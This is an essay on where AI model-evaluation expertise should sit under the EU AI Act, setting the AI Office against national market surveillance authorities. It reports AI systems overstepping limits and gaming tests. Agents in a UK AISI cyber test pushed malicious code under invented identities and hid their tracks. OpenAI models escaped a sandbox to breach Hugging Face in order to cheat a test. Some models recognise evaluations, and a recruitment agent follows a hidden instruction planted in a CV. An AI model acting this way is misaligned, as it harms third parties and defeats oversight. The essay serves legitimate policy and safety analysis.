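# Where Technical Model Evaluation Expertise Should Sit in Multilevel Government

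## Model evaluation and the two levels of AI enforcement in the European Union

Model evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to learn what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and some governments have set up bodies to do so independently. In the European Union, evaluation also helps enforce the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets requirements for companies that develop or sell AI. Two levels of government enforce the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, supervises models that can do many kinds of task. In the 27 member states, market surveillance authorities check AI products already on the market and can order corrections or impose fines. Few people know how to test the most advanced models well, and most public bodies lack the necessary equipment and permissions,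 so policymakers have to decide where to put that expertise.

Suppose that in 2028 a company in Lisbon sells a recruitment agent that reads applications, looks up candidates on the web and writes to them. The agent runs on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) that the company rents from an American developer. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the agent follows it and sends out other applicants' files. The Portuguese authority opens an inquiry, reads the company's documentation and tries the same attack on the product. Testing the product alone can't show whether the company configured the agent carelessly or the underlying model follows planted instructions however carefully a customer sets it up. To find out, somebody has to test the model itself. If the model is at fault, every product built on it, in every member state, has the same vulnerability.

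European law makes the same distinction between AI models and AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and generates outputs from the inputs it receives. The Lisbon agent and chatbots are both examples. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies build it into many different systems. Each system adds instructions, data, tools, filters and sometimes a person who checks the output. An unsafe product can therefore contain a sound model, and a company can use a filter to keep a model's weakness from affecting customers. As a result, testing either the model or the system gives only weak evidence about the other.

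The Act also requires developers of GPAI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and assess the risks. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places a model on the Union market, wherever the company has its seat, so it makes no difference that the developer in the Lisbon case is American.

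### How an evaluation proceeds

Computer security makes a good example, because evaluators have more practice there than almost anywhere else.

Model evaluations start from a risk scenario, which specifies who would do the harm, how they would do it, and what the model would contribute. For example, a small criminal group without specialists might use the model to break into the network of a medium-sized company. Unlike a general claim that the model is a danger to cybersecurity, this scenario lets a tester decide which skill to look for, how much human help to allow, and what to compare the result with, which here is the same group working with a search engine and last year's models.

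The next step is to design a test that stands in for the scenario. For network attacks, this is usually a cyber range, a simulated network with a protected piece of data somewhere inside. The model works as an agent, taking many steps by itself, and succeeds if it retrieves the data. The designers choose how hard the network should be, how many attempts to allow and how much credit to give for partial progress. They also have to make sure that the task can be solved, which is harder than it sounds.

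Evaluators also need access to the model. Testing through the developer's programming interface with all filters on shows what a customer could get from the product, but it shows little about what the model could do for someone who has stolen it or found a way around the filters. Testing for those cases requires the developer to switch off the filters for the evaluator. For some questions, the developer must also let the evaluator train the model further, read its reasoning, or see the company's own test results. Access must last long enough too, since an evaluator who receives a model three days before release can run only the tests that fit in that time.

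Once they have access, the evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training, a step called elicitation. An agent with a poor prompt and no software tools may fail a task that the same model would finish easily under better conditions. If the evaluators stop there, they can wrongly report a dangerous ability as absent, and a more patient attacker may find it later. They can also make the opposite error, giving the model so much help that its success is weak evidence of what it can do in the real world.

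Evaluators run the agent many times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and they keep a full record of each run. They use isolated machines, for reasons that became clear in 2026.

Inexperienced readers of evaluations most often go wrong when interpreting the results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a success as a lower bound, meaning the model can do at least this much. A failure establishes far less. If a model fails forty independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and at a success rate of 3%, a hundred attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95).

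Even expert evaluators can struggle to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, before its release. METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish the limit. It still concluded that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

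The last step is the report. Evaluators decide how much to publish, since a detailed account of a successful attack also shows others how to repeat it, and the developer often has a contractual right to remove confidential material. When a regulator's evaluation could lead to a fine, the company will contest the result, and its lawyers will ask how the agency prompted the model, how many runs it made and whether it left any out.

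### What an evaluator needs

Each of these steps fails if the evaluator lacks something that it cannot improvise on the day. There are five such things:

1. skilled staff;
2. access to the model and to the developer's unpublished evidence;
3. computing power and a contained test environment;
4. knowledge of threats, some of it secret;
5. the legal power to act on the result.

An evaluation team needs people who can build test ranges, people who can get the best performance out of an agent, statisticians, security engineers, and subject experts who can tell whether a model's answer would work. AI developers compete to hire most of them. A regulator could buy finished tests from outside, and many will, but it would still need someone who can judge whether a failed test is due to the model or the tester.

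Evaluators should see a developer's unpublished evidence as well as its model, as a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports illustrates. In these reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it leaves some passages out of the public version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version of the August 2026 report's section on misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against its developer's intentions. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The examples Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public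 evidence suggested, so an equally skilled evaluator with only the published text would have overrated it.

This was a light review of a single document that Anthropic had written, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team, with company hardware and desks and no company veto over what they publish, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's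 own early warning threshold. In both reviews, unpublished material that Anthropic had chosen to share affected what METR could conclude.

In July 2026, an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, showed why such tests need adequate containment. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models, 122 times in all, to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices were common practice. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real, public software project on GitHub, a platform where programmers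 share code. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

AISI stopped everything within an hour of the alert and then reviewed all 122 runs. It found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread across ten runs, but no resulting harm. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions. That 21% is not a stable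 rate, because runs in which agents borrow from one another are not independent trials, and the conditions were unusual.

According to AISI, staff had misconfigured the task in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly concluded that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. Some agents also misbehaved with correct instructions. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran, so general security monitoring raised the alarm afterwards. The institute had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It has since tightened its network controls and says it will require testers to justify internet access. An experienced public evaluator thus got containment wrong, and it caught the error quickly because it had a security team on hand. An agency that tests a frontier model once a year would probably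 lack the security habits and monitoring to do the same.

Besides the AISI case, Anthropic found four similar incidents in tests that another evaluation partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet. Anthropic then used Claude to search 9.2 million flagged transcripts for more incidents and found no others as severe.

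Testers also need computing power. When the developer hosts the model, a tester mostly pays for use, though the cost of many long agent runs adds up. To test a model with downloadable weights, or to run tests that involve further training, the tester needs its own servers or access to someone else's.

### Models that recognise a test

The July incident exposed a further difficulty that more equipment cannot solve. Some models detect that they are being tested, so a good result could mean either that the model behaves well in general or that it does so only when it classifies the situation as a test.

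Developers report the problem in the system cards they publish about new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release in 2026, reports "unverbalized" evaluation awareness of about 29%, according to a tabulation by Failure First, a site that analyses AI failures. "Unverbalized" means that the model showed signs of taking the situation for a test but never mentioned one in its text, so a tester who only reads transcripts would miss them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

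Models' ability to recognize tests hampers alignment tests most. A test of ability measures what a model can do, so its result still holds if the model recognizes the test and tries its best. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* points out that an alignment test has to determine whether a model actually will misbehave. After the July incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Claude models attacked less when researchers replayed the scenario, but also wrote more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models attacked less because of better training or better recognition of tests. The evidence so far does not settle the question.

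A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also serve as an excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation for AISI and read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on grounds that did not hold up, that its targets were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real and uninvolved person did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That advice is sensible, but there is no comparable rule for a clean result from a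 model that recognises tests. The evaluator then has to rely on other evidence, much of which only the developer holds.

### Secret knowledge and legal power

Evaluators need specialist knowledge as well as good laboratories. To test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, they must know which stages of the work stop amateurs, since help with the easy stages makes little difference. The people who know this best tend to work in defence laboratories and intelligence services, and they have good reasons not to publish it. In a 2024 account of its methods, UK AISI argued that state bodies are uniquely able to build such national security information into their tests. In the European Union, the member states hold most of this knowledge. The EU treaties leave national security to each of them, and the Commission depends largely on what national services choose to share.

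The best-known evaluators lack legal power. METR can publish a critical review, and AISI can advise ministers and warn a developer, but neither can order a company to fix or withdraw anything, or force a reluctant company to give it access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies that build them, but a good part of the industry did not. A regulator can fine companies, but it needs findings strong enough to justify the fines. Another body can do the testing, as long as the regulator has a right to the results in a form that survives an appeal.

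### Who may supervise what under the AI Act

The EU changed its division of labour in the summer of 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The Official Journal published the legal text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July (European Union, 2026; Lewis Silkin, 2026). The AI Office's new powers over AI systems followed on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

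| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| GPAI models, with or without systemic risk | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same company or corporate group | The AI Office, apart from the exceptions below |
| AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
| Exceptions to the same-group rule: AI in regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice; certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions | National authorities |
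| AI systems built on another company's model | National authorities |
| Organisations that use an AI system but are outside the provider's group | National authorities |

The original Act made the Commission solely responsible for models. The Omnibus changed Article 75, which covers systems. The AI Office now has exclusive competence when the same provider, or companies within the same undertaking, developed both the system and its model. The Commission gave ChatGPT as an example when it presented the proposal. The AI Office also took over systems within online platforms and search engines that the EU designates as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. For these systems, under the recitals, officials may use information obtained under the platform law to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

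The exceptions exist, according to the regulation, because some areas already have specific sectoral supervision. An AI component in a medical device stays with the medical device authorities, and a bank's credit-scoring system stays with the financial supervisor, even if the bank's own group built the model.

High-risk systems are the largest area of enforcement left to the member states. These systems can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among them. National authorities supervise them unless the system falls to the AI Office under Article 75, but have little to enforce yet. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include late standards and the late appointment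 of national authorities.

In the Lisbon case, Portugal supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If the Portuguese authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can request that information from the AI Office under a paragraph of Article 75 that the Omnibus did not change. The AI Office must then supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days, but the paragraph does not oblige it to run a new test.

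If the American developer instead sold the recruitment agent itself, the AI Office would supervise both the agent and the model. A Portuguese employer that used the agent would still answer to the Portuguese authority. If that authority suspected the developer of an infringement, it could send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it would act. National authorities must help the AI Office with inspections on their territory. The AI Office must notify them before it restricts or withdraws a product on their market, and it passes reports of serious incidents to the authority in the provider's home state. For certain high-risk systems under its supervision that need an outside check before sale, the Commission must assign the tests to notified bodies, the private or public laboratories that certify products under EU law.

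### The case for each level

The argument for concentrating evaluation expertise at EU level starts from the fact that a model is the same in every member state. A cyber range costs as much to build for one country as for 27, and there are too few specialists to staff 27 teams. A developer willing to open its systems to one public evaluator may refuse to open them to dozens, and unpublished evidence is more likely to leak if more bodies hold copies. The European Commission made a version of this case to the member states in *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for a Council working group. It argued that applications built on GPAI models were widespread and increasing, agents were developing fast, and technical experts were lacking. Moving supervision of some systems to the AI Office would use the knowledge the Office gains from supervising models and reduce the exchange of information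 between the EU and national levels.

Consistency matters more for evaluation than for most regulatory work, because results depend heavily on how testers elicit a model's abilities. Competent authorities in Austria and Spain could test the same model with different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts, and one could find a dangerous ability that the other missed. The model would then be judged hazardous in one country and acceptable in the other. Marcelin notes a similar concern among researchers, who see the Act as still mainly decentralised and fear uneven enforcement.

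However, if the AI Office is the only evaluator and elicits a model's ability badly, it misses that ability for all 27 member states, and nobody else is in a position to notice. This is a reason to have more than one competent team in the Union, but not necessarily one in every capital.

The case for the member states is that their authorities are closer to where AI systems are used. A national authority receives the rejected job applicant's complaint, works in the language of the CV, knows how employers in the country hire, and can visit the company's office. It also works beside the labour inspectors, data protection authorities and financial supervisors who enforce other laws on the same conduct. Local knowledge also helps in designing risk scenarios and choosing tests. For example, a filter that works in English may fail in Estonian, and a tester in Brussels might not think to check.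 However, local knowledge does not give an authority access to a model's internals or the means to keep an agent off the open internet during a test.

Which case is stronger depends on whether the fault lies in the model or in how a company used it, and often no one knows that at the start. Agents make this harder to determine. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents complicate the split between the AI Office and national authorities and could delay intervention, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise that supervision requires. In the Lisbon case, Portugal would hold the complaint and the company's logs and the AI Office would hold the legal route to the developer, but neither could be sure which of them should handle the complaint until someone had run the test.

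## The European AI Office as the central evaluator

In the Lisbon case, only the AI Office can make the American developer open its model to a test. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' own duties began, but it still prefers to seek cooperation first. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", talks with a developer about how it assesses and reduces risk, as a "first tool of choice". The Office may use its formal powers when the talks are not enough.

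### From a request to a fine

Four articles of the Act contain the Office's formal powers, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains them in the order the Office would use them.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and a developer's own reports on its model. In the Lisbon case, the Commission would ask how often the model obeyed hidden instructions in the developer's internal tests, and what the developer told its customers about the problem. The Lisbon company could prompt such a request itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office has opened a channel for companies to report the developers of models they build on.

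Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the answers don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can then demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Evaluators can learn little about what a model can do from its source code. They would learn much more from a version without filters, which the phrase "other technical means" seems wide enough to cover.

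Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand that a developer mitigate a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so an Office that can't test well loses much of its power to order safety fixes. The developer can also offer commitments during a formal dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases the same way.

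The last enforcement step is a fine, which Article 101 caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) also reports. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses evaluators access as to one that breaks the safety rules. Christoph describes a lower cap of 1% for companies that withhold information or refuse access, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

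### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Some accounts give 29 August, which is too late because Euractiv reported on 26 August, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the requests went out that week.

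Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the EU's information requests. Most of them were probably asked only about copyright. Euractiv reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

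Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, would not name them. She told Euractiv that the request did not go to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. The questions covered four matters:

- how the company stops people, or an AI, from stealing the model;
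- how much access it gives to external evaluators;
- what it does with safety recommendations from outside;
- how it monitors use of the model after release.

Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on their additional duties under Article 55, which include reporting serious incidents.

The question about external evaluators is the most useful one for a small regulator. The answers should show which models outsiders have already tested and under what conditions, so the Office can focus its own work on the gaps. But documents contain only what the company already knows, so if a developer's own tests missed a dangerous ability, only a second test can find it.

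### Forty people in the safety unit

Published figures for the Office's staff run from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they count different things. The high figure is for the whole Office, including staff who write guidance and promote the use of AI in Europe. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

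The lower figures all describe the safety unit. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people at the end of July. In late September the New York Times put the unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Vacancies, departures or a different treatment of contract staff could easily explain the gap between 36 and "over 40".

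It is less clear where the recruits announced in summer went. On 31 July the Associated Press reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) that the Commission was expanding the Office by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. The safety unit would have roughly doubled if all of them had joined it, but the September figure shows no such increase. Either the recruits had not yet arrived, they went to other units, or the Associated Press mistook the size of the existing team for an increase.

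About 40 people is a generous estimate of how many can test a model, because the unit also reads developers' documents and holds the compliance dialogues. If the unit split its staff evenly among the five types of risk in the Office's tender for outside help, each would get eight people, including managers.

Several obstacles slow the Office's hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) found job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. Low taxes on EU staff make that a good income in most of Europe, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures, and the Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard to raise an offer for a particular candidate. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Recruits must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's specialists, including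 those from Britain and the United States. There is also an informal preference for balance among 27 nationalities.

Despite this, the Office attracted strong researchers, including one from the UK's AISI. At least two Office staff moved to AISI during 2025. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical roles.

The numbers in Transformer's article are out of date, but later events fit its diagnosis. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. In June 2026 Virkkunen put the number at "more than 140". Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, who supports the testing and evaluation of models, closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until summer 2026.

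### Bought-in evaluators

Since the Office can't hire enough specialists, it rents some. In 2025 it put out a tender for technical help with AI safety worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender has six lots. Five deal with one kind of systemic risk each:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
2. cyber offence;
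3. loss of control over AI;
4. harmful manipulation;
5. sociotechnical risks.

The sixth lot pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing agents on complex tasks.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes what the contractors on the five risk lots must deliver. They hold workshops with the Office to work out risk scenarios and the thresholds at which a result should cause concern. They build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and a report template. When the Office asks, they carry out more demanding work, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than without it. They also brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents.

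The Commission will keep the new tests private. Public tests lose their value once developers can train on them, and a model may recognise a test it has seen before. Having its own tests also lets the Office keep testing after the contracts end, provided someone on its staff knows how to run them.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the group that won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety, leads the group. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat models, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the weapons, and Equistamp for building the evaluations. The three-year project includes assessments of frontier models. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, though its announcement doesn't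 name the lead organisation for that lot.

It took six organisations to cover one family of risk, and the budget is small. An even split of the €9.08 million would give each lot about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years, which is less than AI companies pay one senior engineer.

Contractors can't do all of the Office's work. The Commission chooses which model to examine, demands access to it, and decides whether the result justifies a remedy or a fine. It also has to defend the result in court, so it needs its own evaluators.

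Buying in tests also creates conflicts of interest. Most people who know how to test frontier models learned it by working with the companies that make them, and their organisations still depend on those companies for early access and sometimes for income. A contractor that writes a damaging report for the Commission may worry that the developer will stop working with it. Another may have to judge a safeguard that it helped the developer design. A strict ban on working with developers would remove both conflicts, but it would also exclude most of the qualified candidates.

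The AI Office held a workshop on this difficulty and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission has already set binding rules for the Scientific Panel.

### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Its 60 members serve in a personal capacity for two years and can be reappointed. Most work at universities. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists them, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Eleven are from outside the European Economic Area, from countries such as the United States, Canada, Britain and China. The citizenship rule would have prevented the Office from hiring them as staff, and the panel is its only formal way around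 that rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's powers. The strongest is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. A lead expert must make the request with the support of a third of the members, and the Office may still refuse it, for example if it sees a risk to confidential data.

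Panel members can prepare alerts on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. They must therefore prepare these alerts unpaid, in time left over from another job. The panel would be a more independent check on the Office if the Commission paid for alerts that members initiate.

The Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92. It must then check whether the appointment would compromise their other panel work. If so, another member takes over that panel work.

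The regulation bars panel members from working for or contracting with any AI provider in a way that could affect their independence, and it requires them to publish their interests. As worded, the ban concerns an expert's own contracts, so it doesn't clearly cover experts whose employers test models for developers. Nor does it clearly cover ties to the Commission's contractors, such as those of panel member Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI. Nothing suggests that these ties have distorted any advice, and some overlap is hard to avoid in so small a field, but the panel can't always serve as an outside check on the contractors' work as a result.

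The panel is the only part of this central expertise that member states can call on directly. Under Article 69 of the Act, they may use its experts for their own enforcement and may have to pay a fee. A national authority must send its request through the AI Office and state its purpose, and the Office checks that the request is necessary and proportionate. In the Lisbon case, Portugal could borrow an expert in how attackers hide instructions in documents. The expert could design better attacks on the recruitment agent and interpret the company's logs, but would not bring access to the underlying model. The panel's 60 members have other jobs and also advise Brussels, so they can't do much for 27 countries.

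The AI Act's scientific panel has so far spent most of its time on work for Brussels. On 9 October 2026 Virkkunen convened a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November it was still discussing the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, CBRN risks and loss of control.

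### The Hugging Face case

The incidents that prompted that special meeting are the first real test of the Office's reach. In July 2026, according to Stan, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to cheat on the test they were taking. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations during testing.

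Accounts differ on how the Commission found out about the Hugging Face break-in. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both can be true if the notice arrived with the post or after it. Either way, the Commission depended on the company to tell it. The Office had no evaluators at OpenAI who might have noticed the escape, and its power to demand access would not take effect until days after the news broke.

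The more serious problem is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Lawmakers wanted companies to be able to experiment without close supervision by a regulator, and they probably pictured experiments that stay in the laboratory. The Act makes an exception for tests in real-world conditions, but it defines these as trials of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an unplanned break-in fits that definition poorly. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubted in October that the Act covered the two cases, because both happened during testing.

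The Commission's side can answer that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg this. Some of the Act's duties begin before release. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the law did not cover models until launch. The case for the exemption would also be weaker if the model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped. The Commission declined to tell journalists which versions are available there, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

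The dispute is over whether risk assessment is a pre-release activity, and so exempt like the others, or a continuing duty of the company. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the Office can examine a model only once customers have it, and cannot examine what the model does inside the developer's own laboratory. National authorities could not fill the gap, because the Act's exemption applies to them too.

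The Commission has sounded confident in public. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and pointed out that the Commission can recall a model. In October Virkkunen said the existing rules could deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

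Critics see a gap between these statements and the Office's means. Axel Voss, a German MEP from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for the technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to the leaders of the member states in the European Council, in which three civil society groups call for full enforcement, with evaluations, market removal and fines to follow the Commission's information requests. The groups add that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. This last criticism bears most directly on where expertise should sit, because changing the law would not help an Office that could not check the answers it received.

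Since the summer, the Office's work has consisted of asking for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. These asked for every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. Uuk reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

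Four months after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92. On 6 December Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January.

That is not slow by the Commission's standards. When the EU's rules for very large online platforms took effect in August 2023, the Commission opened its first proceedings within months, Christoph notes, and none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. But the team handling those cases had more staff and years of competition cases to draw on.

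An evaluation might also be the wrong tool for this case. It could show how readily Sol breaks out of a test environment, but not why OpenAI's environment failed to contain it, or who noticed and when. That information is in the company's logs and with its employees. The Commission can interview staff during an investigation, but it would need people who have run such tests themselves to ask the right questions.

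## What national market surveillance authorities can test

In the Lisbon case, Portugal is responsible for checking the recruitment agent itself. The Future of Life Institute, which tracks how member states apply the Act, records that the Portuguese government announced in September 2025 that the National Communications Authority, the country's telecoms regulator, would do this work. The first official to investigate why the agent sent out strangers' files would therefore come from an organisation that mostly deals with phone companies.

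Market surveillance methods carry over from one product to another. Member states have long employed inspectors to check toys, lifts and phone chargers after they go on sale, under rules that a 2019 EU regulation brought together. An inspector reads the manufacturer's file, buys samples (under a false name if necessary) and sends them to a laboratory, which takes them apart or measures them against a technical standard. If the product fails, the authority can order a repair, a withdrawal from shops or a recall from customers. Article 74 of the AI Act extends these rules to AI by treating every AI system that the Act covers as a "product" under the 2019 regulation.

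Product testing suits the recruitment agent imperfectly. Chargers of the same model are nearly identical and don't change on the shelf, whereas the agent runs on servers, may behave differently tomorrow and can give two answers to the same CV. Inspectors also have no standard to test it against because the European standards are late. The Act requires outside assessment only for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, so the Lisbon company will have assessed its own tool before sale, and Portugal's test may be the first by anyone outside the company.

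### What the Act demands and allows

The Digital Omnibus barely changed the rules on national authorities. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves Articles 74, 78, 79 and 84 unchanged, and in Article 70 changes only the paragraph on guidance to companies. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act in full.

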